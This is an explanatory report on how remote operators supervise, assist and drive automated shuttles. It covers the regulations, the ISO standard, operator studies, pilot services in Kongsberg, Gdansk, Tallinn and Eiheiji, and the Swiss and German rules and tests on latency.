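French law allows only an authorised person with a driving licence for the vehicle's category to carry out remote intervention. Anyone running a service therefore has to know which control-room tasks count as remote intervention. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding analysis, examines these tasks one by one.

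Remote intervention covers switching the automated driving system on or off; ordering, changing or interrupting a manoeuvre; and approving a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. It also covers changing the route or the stops, but the ministry would limit this to responses to a hazard or fault. Rerouting a shuttle to avoid a danger a hundred metres ahead would therefore count, but skipping a stop that nobody wants to use would not, because that is a commercial decision.

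By the same reasoning, the ministry leaves out opening the doors, adjusting the heating, talking to passengers and calling the emergency services. The people who do these tasks do not need a driving licence for the shuttle. But the tasks can still affect safety, so the service operator must authorise those people and include the tasks in its safety case.

Zooming in with a camera is harder to classify. If the automated driving system uses the same camera, zooming changes what the vehicle perceives and may make it miss a hazard. The ministry suggests allowing zoom only when the vehicle is at a standstill, and letting it move off only after its perception has returned to normal. Separate cameras for the operator would avoid the problem but require more equipment.

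The ministry decides whether one person should hold several tasks by considering what a driver would need to see and control in the second or so it takes to react to a danger. The person who releases a manoeuvre should also view the enlarged picture, because two people might reach conflicting decisions. Colleagues can handle passenger enquiries, calls to the police and timetable changes. They can also take on a second vehicle, since what happens around one shuttle rarely has an immediate effect on the other. Boarding is less clear. An ordinary bus driver looks after passengers getting on and off, but a shuttle is stationary at that point, so someone else could do it.

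One second is an odd measure for remote assistance, which should never be time-critical. An operator may take ten seconds to decide whether to release a shuttle, during which a passenger may stand up or catch a coat in the door. A longer window would give the operator more reason to keep the cabin in view, but it would not require the same person to answer questions about connections.

### When a passenger needs help

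If a passenger collapses between stops, someone has to answer the call, look into the cabin, send for an ambulance and decide where the shuttle should stop. When a remote operator is part of the safety concept, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires an audiovisual link between passengers and the operator, according to the French Ministry for Transportation. The operator must also be able to see inside and around the vehicle and open its powered doors.

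Under the French classification, a colleague without the right licence may reassure the passenger and open the doors, but only the authorised operator may choose a new stopping place. If the passenger service is in another town, handing over to the operator could take valuable time. It would be safer to bring the operator into every emergency call from the start and let the colleague stay on the line with the passenger.

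Passengers also need a way to stop the shuttle themselves. Draft French rules for urban shuttles provide for a button or handle that stops the shuttle immediately if it is at a station or just leaving one. Elsewhere, the shuttle stops as soon as it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and no later than 30 seconds after the request. The operator can cancel the request before then.

At 18 km/h, a shuttle covers 150 metres in 30 seconds, which may be enough to clear a junction or reach a place where an ambulance can pull up. For a suspected heart attack, the operator might cancel the stop and send the shuttle on to the next station. Driving on with smoke in the cabin could be fatal, so the operator needs to see inside before cancelling the stop. If the connection is down, nobody can cancel it and the shuttle stops, which is the right default when nobody outside knows what has happened.

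Kettwich and colleagues expect passenger emergencies and vehicle faults to require human support even if vehicles eventually drive themselves everywhere.

### The international standard

The international standard for remote support of slow automated vehicles, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), covers Level 4 vehicles that carry passengers or goods on predefined routes at up to 32 km/h (8.89 m/s). It excludes strategic decisions and daily start-up and shutdown.

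It covers remote monitoring, assistance and driving, and the monitoring extends to the passengers and the connection. Remote assistance begins when the vehicle sends a "request for information", and remote driving when it sends a "request for driving". The French ministry, by contrast, also provides for interventions that an operator or passenger initiates.

The standard describes six scenarios. Four can occur on any ordinary lap: pulling out of a bus bay, entering a junction without traffic lights, entering one with lights while relying on the signal alone, and entering one with lights while also checking for traffic from both sides. The other two are passing an obstacle and meeting conditions outside the design domain, such as bad weather. If a shuttle needs help at every bus bay, the operator of a route with ten bus bays gets ten requests a lap even when nothing goes wrong. The DLR catalogue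 concentrates on disruptions, so a service that used it alone could underestimate the routine work.

One of the measures in the standard helps to explain why ISO restricts remote driving so tightly. The "distance error due to latency" is the largest difference between the actual distance to the fastest other road user and the distance the remote operator sees. For a vehicle coming head-on, the error is roughly

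*s* = (*v*ₛ + *v*ₒ)*T*,

where *v*ₛ is the shuttle's speed, *v*ₒ is the other vehicle's speed and *T* is the delay before the operator sees the picture. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 32 km/h towards a car doing 50 km/h, with the average 202-millisecond delay that Testouri and colleagues measured. The car is then 4.6 metres closer than it appears on the screen. Halving the shuttle's speed reduces the error by only 0.9 metres, because the car contributes most of it. A speed limit for the shuttle is therefore not enough, and the conditions for remote driving also have to take account of the surrounding traffic.

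The EU regulation is stricter than the ISO standard on remote driving. It forbids the remote intervention operator to drive and requires the automated driving system to keep control throughout.

### Six ways past the van

Brecht and colleagues showed eight experts from research and industry five simulated scenes, including the one with the van and the solid line. The experts compared six methods of helping the vehicle. The table shows their ranking for the van scene, with 1 as the best, and two rankings averaged over all five scenes.

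| Method | What the operator does | Blocked lane | Coping with a poor network | Controllability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct control | Steers, accelerates and brakes | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Shared control | Drives, while the vehicle corrects unsafe inputs | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Trajectory guidance | Defines a trajectory for the vehicle to follow | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Waypoint guidance | Marks points, from which the vehicle plans a path | 4 | 3 | 3 |
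| Collaborative planning | Chooses a path that the vehicle proposes | 1 (tied) | 2 | 5 |
| Perception modification | Corrects the vehicle's model of its surroundings | 1 (tied) | 1 | 6 |

The van suits remote assistance because it is stationary, easy to see and confined to a short stretch of road. The operator sends a single decision, so a brief network problem matters less than it would if they were steering continuously. However, controllability is poor because the operator generally cannot adjust the decision after sending it.

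The two methods that tied for first place carry different risks. With perception modification, the operator would presumably mark the space beyond the solid line as drivable and let the vehicle plan its own way through. But the vehicle's veto relies on the same model of its surroundings that the operator edits, so if the operator deletes a real object by mistake, the vehicle may no longer avoid it. Collaborative planning does not change this model, and the experts ranked it best for limiting the harm from operator errors, so it is the better choice for the van. Perception modification is more useful when the vehicle has mistaken a plastic sheet for a solid obstacle, because choosing a different path would not correct that mistake.

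The experts preferred shared control for a left turn across busy oncoming traffic, where the gaps keep changing. Half of them thought perception modification could not handle this situation. Brecht and colleagues therefore recommend equipping vehicles with shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification. A shuttle service may not need all three, since it can plan a fixed route that avoids difficult left turns or ask the city to install a traffic light.

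These rankings are opinions, because the experts watched videos and did not operate a vehicle with any of the methods. They also assumed that direct control and trajectory guidance came without collision avoidance, which partly explains why both ranked low. The result for the van is plausible, but trials with operators could change the ranking.

### Staying attentive and learning when to wait

An operator also has to recognise when a stationary shuttle needs no help. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 participants monitor three to nine simulated vehicles at a time in 15-minute trials. They watched for stuck vehicles and could assign them to another operator. Each vehicle sent a short text explaining why it had stopped, and a timer showed how long it had been stationary.

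The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether it needed help or not (*r* = 0.83). Passenger stops accounted for 54% of the unnecessary interventions. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see whether people were still boarding or the vehicle had failed. Some asked for a camera in the cabin or messages about boarding. Shuttles make many such stops, so this finding is directly relevant to their control rooms.

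The vehicle's text had the strongest influence. Participants intervened in 92% of cases when it contained a request for help and held back in 94% when it did not. The vehicle has to remain safe when a request goes unanswered, as in the other 8% of cases.

Bogg and Birrell also tested an amber border that appeared around a vehicle's video after ten seconds at a standstill. They expected it to help people notice stuck vehicles, but participants intervened more often when the border failed to appear, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers think the border reassured people that the vehicle had detected the stop. It reduced needless interventions, but it could also discourage necessary ones. The trials were short and the participants were playing a role, so the experiment does not show how well operators pay attention at the end of a night shift.

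Training should therefore include practice in waiting, for example while a passenger in a wheelchair boards slowly. Industry guidance summarised by the French Ministry for Transportation recommends teaching theory and giving hands-on practice with every interface input that operators will use. It also recommends particular attention to the limits of the design domain and local traffic rules. The catalogues can supply exercises for events that a new operator might not meet for months.

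Training cannot make up for bad working conditions. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024), which covers driverless passenger cars, makes the fleet operator responsible for training, working conditions and incident procedures. The same duties make sense for shuttles, because their remote operators also spend long periods watching vehicles that need no help.

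### Events on nobody's list

A catalogue gives designers, trainers and test engineers the same cases to work from. It also lets an authority check whether the applicant has considered the difficult ones. The EU regulation requires scenarios in which the remote operator is absent, and an assessment of the risk that the operator makes a mistake or misunderstands the vehicle.

No catalogue can cover every situation. Kettwich and colleagues present theirs as a living document, and the Birmingham study found a new kind of disruption at a single site. Further interviews would probably have given Medojevic and colleagues new scenarios, but they did not check this. Even a complete list can become outdated when a new hotel opens or a bus lane changes.

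Ma and colleagues identified 20 hazards by tracing how the tasks of people and machines can fail, including tasks shared between the vehicle and the control room. Starting from tasks helps because the analysis can cover the effects of an event that nobody foresaw. A runaway parade float, for example, could lead to a missed detection, an unanswered request or a wrongly released manoeuvre. The analysis can still miss ways in which two tasks interfere with each other.

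For everything else, the vehicle needs a safe default. If it cannot interpret a scene, it should stop, request help and wait until someone answers. This handles many unforeseen events, provided the vehicle detects that something is wrong. For example, if venue staff reverse a one-way road and the shuttle misreads the temporary sign, it may drive into oncoming traffic without requesting help. To prevent this, the venue would have to warn the control centre in advance.

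Stopping is still the wrong response in some places, such as on a level crossing. Because a shuttle's route is fixed, its planners can mark every such place in advance and decide for each one whether the shuttle should wait before it or continue to the far side.

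## Shuttles running with no staff on board: Kongsberg and Eiheiji

In autumn 2021, an EasyMile EZ10 shuttle carried passengers around a technology park in Kongsberg, Norway, for a little over six weeks with no staff on board. In May 2023, the Japanese town of Eiheiji began running small electric carts with no staff on board on a path for pedestrians and cyclists. Both services were slow and kept away from ordinary traffic, and both moved the person responsible, called a supervisor, to a control centre.

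### The Kongsberg shuttle

The Kongsberg service was part of Sohjoa Last Mile, an EU-funded project that also ran shuttles in Gdansk and Tallinn. Sohjoa Last Mile's *The Kongsberg Pilot* (2022) puts the route at 1.7 km, with ten stops. *Driverless robot bus pilot in Norway opened*, a notice from Metropolia, the university that led the project, gives about 3.4 km, which is exactly double and may count both directions. The shuttle was limited to 11 km/h and averaged 6.7 km/h, a fast walking pace.

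At the time, EasyMile allowed its shuttles to run without staff only where somebody controlled access, mainly to keep out unsupervised children and other vulnerable people. The park met that condition, although the shuttle still shared the road with lorries and forklifts. The park's hills were steeper than the shuttle was designed to handle, so it was limited to a flat area where many people could just as easily walk.

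The project took staff off the shuttle in stages. From 21 June, an operator rode on board. In August, supervisors practised in the control centre while the operator on board remained in charge. From 30 August, the supervisor was responsible, and the operator rode along out of uniform and behaved like a passenger until needed. The driverless phase began on 21 September. Only three people had qualified as supervisors: two from the bus company Vy and an engineer from Applied Autonomy, the firm running the trial. Their extra training took two days, but the Vy staff already knew the vehicle from another route.

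EasyMile set conditions for each step, including no unexplained emergency stops and fewer than one emergency stop of any kind per ten hours. Before the driverless phase, the shuttle failed to meet two of the conditions. It had made one unexplained stop, and it had met other vehicles in its way more than three times an hour. EasyMile still let the trial continue. The project considered the limit on emergency stops met, but its own totals seem to contradict this. It recorded 241 stops over 1,628 km, or about one an hour at the shuttle's average speed. EasyMile was willing to disregard stops caused by programming errors, which may explain the difference.

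### What the supervisor could do

The supervisor watched three cameras, showing the road ahead, the road behind and the cabin. The supervisor could stop the shuttle, talk to the passengers, close individual stops and cancel bookings. After an emergency stop, they could confirm that it was safe to continue. If they could not tell from the desk, a field operator had to walk to the shuttle and check.

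The supervisor could not drive the shuttle or send it around an obstacle. EasyMile had a function for passing obstacles automatically, but left it switched off because the cameras did not show enough for a supervisor to approve the manoeuvre. When a badly parked car blocked the way, the field operator therefore had to walk to the shuttle. The Norwegian road authority worried that a stranded shuttle would disrupt traffic and lead to dangerous situations, so it required somebody to be able to reach the shuttle within five minutes.

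| | Staff on board | No staff on board |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance driven | 1,628 km | 358 km |
| Automatic emergency stops | 241 | 59 |
| Automatic emergency stops per 100 km | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Operator interventions | 473 | 25 |
| Operator interventions per 100 km | 29.1 | 7.0 |
| Emergency stops made by an operator | 0 | 0 |
| Time in manual mode | 6.8% | 8.7% |

Sohjoa Last Mile credits small route corrections and better parking with a large fall in both stops and interventions. Interventions per kilometre fell by about three quarters, but emergency stops per kilometre did not fall. The share of time in manual mode rose because a shuttle that needed help had to wait for someone to arrive on foot.

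Parked vehicles caused most of the interruptions. Staff asked drivers to move, left flyers on windscreens and reported repeat offenders to the park's security service. These measures probably helped the shuttle more than any technical change. Delivery vans were harder to handle because they were allowed to stop where they did. When a van was likely to block the shuttle for several laps, the operator went back on board until it had gone.

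### The connection at Kongsberg

The video and the supervisor's stop command both depended on the mobile connection. At first, the control centre's network was incompatible with EasyMile's video system. Using a virtual private network to get around this added a noticeable delay, so the team used a mobile 5G router until it had fixed the network settings. After that, the connection was stable, and the shuttle never went out of service because of it.

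The cameras caused more problems. The picture sometimes froze while the map kept updating, which suggested that the fault was not in the network, but the team never found the cause. Bright sunlight also impaired the supervisor's view. Whenever staff noticed a camera problem, an operator went back on board. That is a sensible fallback for a trial with two people looking after one shuttle, but it would be expensive for a fleet.

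The project reported no lost connection during the driverless phase and did not describe what the shuttle would have done if one had occurred. The two Vy operators were confident that it would stop for any obstacle, even if the cameras failed and the supervisor could not see. This is reassuring about collisions, but it leaves open whether the shuttle would have continued to the next stop or halted in the road, and how the passengers would have contacted anyone.

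The service ended on 4 November 2021. By then, 112 passengers had used the driverless service. The budget was limited, and driving on snow was outside the design domain for driverless operation. The service saved no labour, since it took two people, the supervisor and the field operator, to look after one vehicle, and the field operator spent much of the day waiting. The operators suggested that one person with a tablet could do both jobs for a single shuttle.

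### Remote control in Gdansk and Tallinn

The Gdansk trial, also in autumn 2021, ran through the city's largest municipal cemetery. It was meant to go further than the Kongsberg trial by letting an operator drive the shuttle remotely. That plan failed, mainly because of the mobile network, according to Sohjoa Last Mile's *Guidelines for organisational set up to launch fully autonomous mobility services*.

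The operator needed about 10 megabits per second of data from the shuttle. The connection often dropped to 5 or 6, sometimes to 2, and sometimes failed. One 200-metre stretch never had enough capacity, so the shuttle slowed to 5 km/h there and a safety driver stayed on board. The team tried Poland's four largest networks, and none was good enough all the time. It also tried controlling the shuttle from Estonia, but the shuttle became so slow that the team gave up.

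The network was worst when the cemetery was full of visitors with mobile phones, which was also when parked cars and pedestrians most often got in the way. The team eventually planned to use remote control on weekdays and put an operator on board at weekends. The daily log records remote operation on only 7 of 31 days. A coverage survey on a quiet morning would have missed the problem, so anyone planning a shuttle for a stadium or an exhibition centre should measure the network during an event.

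Late in the trial, the city learned that the shuttle's safety sensors were off in manual mode. An operator driving with a blurred picture would therefore have had no automatic obstacle detection when it was most useful. The EZ10 keeps its sensors on in manual mode. Since this evidently varies between manufacturers, buyers need to ask about it before signing a contract.

A pilot on a university campus in Tallinn used the Iseauto, the same model of shuttle as in Gdansk. According to *Tallinn Pilot Report 2021* (Läll, Kalda and colleagues, 2021), a safety person usually stayed outside the shuttle but within 50 metres of it, carrying a radio transmitter with an emergency button. The shuttle stopped if it lost the transmitter's signal. The team also programmed the shuttle to make an emergency stop if it lost its connection during remote driving, and tested this successfully.

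Läll and colleagues warn that braking hard from only 7 km/h can make unprepared standing passengers fall and hurt themselves. The shuttle in Tallinn was slower than most cyclists, and its passengers tended to assume that nothing could happen to them. A shuttle that brakes hard every time it loses its connection could therefore injure its passengers even when the road is empty.

The team found that 40 megabits per second in each direction was enough for remote driving. On the main route, 5G downloads were several times faster than 4G, but uploads ran at about 38 to 48 megabits per second on both. The operator mainly needs data uploaded from the shuttle, so 5G brought little benefit. On an access road between a six-storey building and some trees, uploads on both networks fell to 12 megabits per second at the worst point. The team recommended 4G, which they found more stable.

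They also had faults that a remote operator would struggle to notice or fix. A bracket holding a laser scanner broke, fuses blew, and a door closed crookedly, leaving a gap of a few centimetres. A remote operator can easily tell when a camera has failed, but a person on board may hear or smell a failing part before it breaks. Fitting sensors to every moving part would cost too much.

### A driverless service on a guide line

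Eiheiji's carts avoided many of these problems by following a cable. They ran for about 2 km along a former railway line that the town had turned into a path for pedestrians and cyclists. Each cart detected the magnetic field of a cable laid in the path, and radio tags also marked the route. The cart therefore did not have to calculate where to steer, but it could not swerve around obstacles. Its speed was limited to 12 km/h.

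As at Kongsberg, staff left the vehicles gradually. According to 国土交通省, Japan's transport ministry, the first approvals in 2020 covered one remote driver for two carts, and approval for three carts followed that November. The ministry's *福井県永平寺町における無人自動運転移動サービスの試験運行の概要* (2020) shows that an attendant still sat in the rear seat when a trial service started in December. The path had 12 road crossings. The carts had a laser scanner and a stereo camera to detect obstacles, and a bumper switch that stopped them on contact.

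The Level 4 approval of March 2023 removed the need for a remote driver as well, because the cart could stop safely by itself after a fault or a sudden change in the weather, according to 国土交通省's *国内初！ 運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について* (2023). The operating company then had to register the passenger service and obtain a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. It received the permit on 11 May and opened the service on 21 May, according to 国土交通省's *国内初！運転者を配置しないレベル４での自動運転移動サービスの開始について* (2023).

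The permit, 福井県公安委員会's *対象者許可票* (2023), allowed three round trips an hour at weekends and on holidays, the last at 3 p.m. On weekdays and in winter, the carts could run on demand. They could not run at night, in thick fog, or in rain or snow heavy enough to hide pedestrians from the sensors. According to the permit, a stopped cart would leave about 1.5 metres free on its right, enough for a pedestrian or cyclist to pass. It would therefore obstruct traffic much less than a shuttle blocking a lane in Kongsberg.

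Under Japan's Road Traffic Act, as amended in April 2023, the supervisor must make sure that the remote monitoring equipment is working and end driverless operation at once if it is not. After an accident, the supervisor must also call the emergency services and send someone to the scene. If the connection has failed, ending driverless operation at once depends on the cart's ability to stop by itself.

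One supervisor could look after up to three carts, according to 永平寺町's presentation *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023). This saved on drivers' wages, but few passengers shared the remaining costs. 永平寺町's *推薦調書（実装部門）* gives an average of 63.9 passengers a day in 2019 and 9.9 in 2021, when the pandemic reduced demand.

### The collision with a parked bicycle

On 29 October 2023, a cart with four passengers hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. This was the first accident in Japan involving a Level 4 vehicle. The cart detected the contact and made an emergency stop, and nobody was hurt. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the town had concluded that the cart failed to recognise the bicycle.

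A supervisor might have prevented the collision. At 4 km/h, a cart moves 1.1 metres a second. If the video delay were 0.2 seconds, as in the Luxembourg tests, and the supervisor took one second to react, the cart would travel about 1.3 metres before it began to brake. The bicycle was standing still, so a supervisor watching the front camera closely would probably have had time to stop the cart.

That is a lot to expect of a supervisor, who would have had to notice on a video screen that a pedal stuck out into the cart's path, possibly while watching two other carts. The cart would not have alerted the supervisor, because it had not detected a problem. Nobody can supervise three vehicles in this way for hours, and in Tallinn the safety person once went 58 days with only one intervention.

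The town suspended the service until it knew the cause, according to AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended*, and planned to improve the carts' ability to recognise objects. Improving recognition was the right first step, because closer supervision would have relied on the remote supervisor, the person least able to see the bicycle's pedal. Keeping parked bicycles away from the guide line would also have helped. The carts follow a fixed line, so the town could mark exactly how much room they need.

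Eiheiji's Level 4 service was running at weekends and on holidays by June 2024, when Arab News Japan (2024) reported technical and financial problems in its first year. 桃田 (2026) reported in *まさかの休止！運転手のいない｢自動運転レベル4｣先駆的だった永平寺町の事業が休止を決断したワケ* that the town suspended the service on 31 March 2026. The national government had treated the town as a test bed for both the technology and the law.

### Why RABus kept its safety drivers

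The RABus project in the German state of Baden-Württemberg kept a driver on board throughout. From October 2024, it ran 9.2-tonne shuttles in ordinary traffic in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim. eVersum built the shuttles, and the supplier ZF automated them. In 2025, the project raised their top speed in automated mode to 54 km/h for a rural section. More than 1,600 people rode in them.

Verkehrsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *RABus Abschlussbericht* (2026) explains that the project kept its safety drivers because Level 4 requires brakes and steering that remain safe when a component fails, and these were still in development and not yet on sale. The driver therefore served as the backup. The law also required that a person be able to override the automated system at any time.

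ZF designed the vehicle around this backup. Software limited how quickly the wheels could turn, so that a wrong steering command would make the shuttle drift slowly enough for the driver to correct it. If the shuttle exceeded a speed or steering limit, the system switched off automated driving and handed control to the driver. Before the trial, engineers fed in faulty manoeuvres to check that drivers could keep the shuttle in its lane.

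A remote supervisor could not have taken over this job. At 54 km/h, a shuttle covers 15 metres a second, so if it veers three degrees off course, it moves almost 0.8 metres sideways in a second, enough to put it in the oncoming lane on many roads. The driver on board feels the swerve and already has a steering wheel in front of them. A supervisor would first have to see the swerve on a screen, and at Kongsberg could then only have pressed stop.

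The shuttle also needed the driver's confirmation before it entered junctions and roundabouts, and at pedestrian crossings and bus stops. A control centre could give these confirmations while the shuttle waits, though this would add to the routine requests on every lap. RABus was not close to reducing staff in any case, because each shuttle had a place for a system operator as well as the safety driver.

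The cautious approach at RABus is compatible with the driverless running at Kongsberg. At 11 km/h, a shuttle can stop within a few metres and has about one twenty-fourth of the kinetic energy it would have at 54 km/h. EasyMile and Eiheiji accepted low speeds and restricted routes so that they could remove the staff, while RABus paid for staff to be able to run at a useful speed. Kongsberg's passengers asked for a faster shuttle, which would have made the supervisor's job harder.

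### What a supervisor has time to prevent

The Kongsberg shuttle made 300 automatic emergency stops over the whole trial, and the people responsible for it made none. This is limited evidence from one quiet route, but it makes sense to leave emergency stops to the shuttle. At 11 km/h, a shuttle would travel about 3.7 metres before a supervisor with the same video delay and reaction time could apply the brakes, and gentle braking would take another two metres. The supervisor would therefore brake too late if somebody stepped off the kerb three metres ahead.

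Even a driver at the wheel can intervene too late. On 13 May 2026, an automated bus in Komatsu, Japan, scraped a kerb with its front left corner as it drove through the station's turning area. The driver, who was responsible for watching the system, stopped the bus only after the contact, according to 小松市's *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の調査結果及び運行再開について* (2026). A remote supervisor would have had less warning and a worse view of the kerb.

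Supervisors are more useful once the vehicle has stopped. In Tallinn, the door closed after a fixed time even if people were still in the doorway, and a sensor above it helped only a little. The door closed gently enough for a child to push it open again, but a supervisor watching the doorway could still keep the shuttle from leaving with a coat or bag caught. The crooked door would be harder to notice, since a gap of a few centimetres might not show up on camera.

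Just before departure is also the best time to deal with standing passengers. Läll and colleagues point out that stopping a moving shuttle because someone is standing may cause the fall the operator wants to prevent. A supervisor who sees someone standing while the shuttle is still at the stop can ask them to sit down before it leaves. After an emergency stop, a passenger may have fallen, so the shuttle should not move off until someone has looked into the cabin.

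Passengers can also feel trapped when nothing is physically wrong. After one safety stop in Tallinn, the doors stayed shut and the shuttle made announcements in English, which caused mild panic. A supervisor could have explained the stop in Estonian and, if necessary, opened the doors. In Gdansk, passengers could not talk to the remote operator, and the city recommended adding at least a call button.

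Long blockages need someone on the ground as well. The Kongsberg supervisor could see that a van was in the way and call for help within seconds, but the shuttle moved again only after the field operator walked over. This arrangement worked on a 1.7-kilometre route with the control centre in the same park. A service with ten shuttles across a town would need several people on standby, or shuttles that could pass a parked van with a supervisor's permission.

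## Driving by remote control: the Swiss delay tests and Germany's 2025 ordinance

At Kongsberg, a field operator had to walk to the shuttle whenever a badly parked car blocked it, because nobody in the control centre could steer. Remote driving would save that walk, but the shuttle's steering and brakes would depend on the mobile network during the manoeuvre. A Swiss research project tested how much delay a remote driver can cope with, and Germany has set a legal limit.

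### The Swiss project and its five levels

Zumkehr, Scherwey and Hanachi (2026), in *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge*, describe a project that universities, testing firms and the vehicle developer Loxo began in April 2023 with money from the Swiss federal roads office. The partners narrowed about 1,000 possible requirements for remote operation to 247, of which 193 concern cybersecurity. They published their report in February 2025.

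The Swiss tests used two vehicles on a test track, the Smartshuttle of the Bern University of Applied Sciences and the Loxo Alpha, which carries goods, according to Jackson in *LOXO Alpha & Digital Driver*. The steering results should carry over to a passenger shuttle of similar size, but passengers, unlike parcels, can fall when the vehicle brakes.

The project sorted remote operation into five levels.

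| Level | What the operator does | When the operator uses it | Speed limit | What triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Local remote control | Drives while standing within 6 m | The connection or camera view is too poor for level 2 | 6 km/h | Loss of the remote control's signal |
| 2. Remote driving | Drives over a network | The automated driving system cannot drive, or the manoeuvre is complex | 6 km/h | Too much delay in the video or the commands |
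| 3. Assistance with speed control | Draws a path and controls speed and lights | The vehicle has stood still too long, or right of way is unclear | That of the road | Loss of the internet connection or the automated driving system |
| 4. Assistance with the path only | Draws or confirms a path | The vehicle asks for a path or a confirmation | That of the road | As for level 3 |
| 5. Monitoring | Watches | Normal operation | That of the road | As for level 3 |

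An operator is meant to intervene as little as possible, and to drive the vehicle remotely only when assistance has failed. If the network is too poor for remote driving, somebody has to go to the vehicle and steer it from close by. Germany sets the same 6-metre limit for manual driving from outside a driverless vehicle.

Remote driving is the only level at which delay alone triggers a stop. In an interview by Sauvain in *When no one is behind the wheel*, the project's leaders say that delay has almost no effect on safety when the operator only assists or monitors, since the vehicle is driving itself. This is convincing for levels 4 and 5, but at level 3 the operator also controls the speed, so a late order to slow down could affect safety if the vehicle had not detected the reason to slow down.

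### What the slalom tests measured

Drivers steered the vehicles through a slalom at up to 6 km/h while the researchers held the delay constant at 110, 250, 550, 700 or 850 milliseconds. The researchers compared the vehicles' paths and found them stable and precise even at 850 milliseconds. The project also ran parking tests. At 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds, drivers could still manoeuvre but had to concentrate harder, Sauvain reports. They found the long delays demanding but manageable with training.

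Zumkehr and colleagues describe the 850 milliseconds as network latency, which, taken literally, excludes the time needed to capture, compress and display the video. Those steps probably accounted for most of the delay in the Luxembourg tests. If the Swiss figure does exclude them, the drivers coped with a total delay of more than 850 milliseconds.

Zumkehr and colleagues do not give the number of drivers, so the result may partly reflect the skill of a few practised people. Their conclusion that the tests prove remote driving feasible under real conditions is too strong, because the tests were a slalom at constant delay on a test track. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h moves 1.2 metres in 850 milliseconds, so a driver who can steer precisely between fixed markers may still see that pedestrian too late.

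### From milliseconds to metres

A vehicle moving at a steady speed *v* travels

*d* = *v* × *t*

during a delay *t*. At 6 km/h, or 1.67 metres a second, 850 milliseconds corresponds to 1.4 metres. At 30 km/h it corresponds to 7.1 metres, which is longer than many shuttles.

The total delay is the time the image takes to reach the driver plus the time the driver's command takes to reach the brakes. The shuttle keeps moving during this delay and the driver's reaction time, and then needs further distance to brake. With a reaction time of one second and gentle braking at 2.4 m/s², a shuttle with a total delay of 850 milliseconds stops in 3.7 metres from 6 km/h and in 30 metres from 30 km/h.

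Steering suffers even more than the distance suggests. Suppose the shuttle is following a bend with a radius *R* of 50 metres. The road straightens, but the wheels stay turned until the driver's correction arrives. By then the shuttle is off its line by about

*y* = *d*² / (2*R*).

The sideways error is 2 centimetres at 6 km/h and 50 centimetres at 30 km/h, because it grows with the square of the speed. A driver at walking pace can correct a 2-centimetre error without noticing it, which helps to explain the good slalom results. A 50-centimetre error could put the shuttle against a kerb or a cyclist.

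To keep the delay distance at 1.4 metres, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h would need a delay of no more than 170 milliseconds. Even then, the faster shuttle would be less safe, because it takes far longer to brake and hits harder. The project's leaders told Sauvain that there are no tested concepts for remote driving at higher speeds. They see remote driving as a way to free a stuck vehicle, for which 6 km/h is enough.

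### Why a changing delay is harder

All five delays in the slalom were constant, and a driver can learn to compensate for a constant delay. At 6 km/h with a delay of 850 milliseconds, the driver starts each turn 1.4 metres early, and this becomes a habit after a few turns. If the delay then falls to 110 milliseconds, the driver should start only 18 centimetres early, but turns too soon out of habit. At 30 km/h, the same change in delay would reduce the distance needed from 7.1 metres to 0.9 metres.

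A changing delay also distorts the apparent speed. If the delay grows at a rate *r*, in seconds per second, a shuttle travelling at speed *v* appears on the screen to travel at *v*(1 − *r*). When the delay grows by 0.3 seconds over one second, a shuttle travelling at 6 km/h appears to slow to 4.2 km/h, and when the delay shrinks at the same rate, it appears to speed up to 7.8 km/h. The driver may react to a change of speed that never happened, and the resulting command reaches the shuttle after another unknown delay.

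Delay varies on mobile networks, for example when a vehicle switches between radio cells. The control centre can even out the variation by holding every picture until it reaches a fixed age, but then the driver always works with the longest tolerable delay. Zumkehr and colleagues list variable latency among the problems that still need work, so the 850 milliseconds are best read as the delay drivers can manage under ideal network conditions.

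### What the results mean for Swiss law

Switzerland's rules for driverless vehicles are in the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), in force since 1 March 2025. The research supports Articles 34 to 43, which cover responsibilities, operators' qualifications and the technical conditions for driverless operation. Articles 34 to 36 assign the responsibilities, and the five levels are meant to show which responsibilities an operator has at a given moment. Sauvain explains that, under Article 35, an operator counts as the vehicle's driver while directly controlling it.

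One operator can monitor several vehicles but can handle only one at a time at levels 2 to 4. Switzerland has no standard legal training for the job. The project recommends a certificate for each level, with practice in connection failures and false alarms.

The Swiss rules have had little testing in practice. As of February 2026, no vehicle had type approval under the ordinance, and every Swiss shuttle was still running under the rules for pilot projects, according to Zumkehr and colleagues. A further study will use PostAuto's AmiGo pilot to examine how operators work with a larger fleet.

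### Germany's limit on delay

Germany regulates remote driving separately, through the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025. It applies to cars, buses and goods vehicles that a person steers from a control station, whether or not the vehicle can also drive itself. It does not change the rules on automated vehicles and their technical supervision, so an operator who wanted to use both remote and automated driving on one shuttle would presumably need both sets of approvals.

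The ordinance defines the delay distance (*Fahrtverzug*) as the distance in metres that the vehicle covers without the remote driver's control because of latency. The latency used in the calculation is the time from camera to screen plus the time a command takes to get from the control station to the vehicle's actuators. This total may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the keeper takes extra measures.

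Above 0.2 seconds, the control station has to warn the driver and display a lower speed, at which the delay distance is no longer than it was with a delay of 0.2 seconds:

*v*ₙₑw = *v* × 0.2 / *t*.

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has to slow to 40, and one travelling at 30 has to slow to 24. The driver reduces the speed, taking the traffic into account, so a burst of delay does not cause hard braking.

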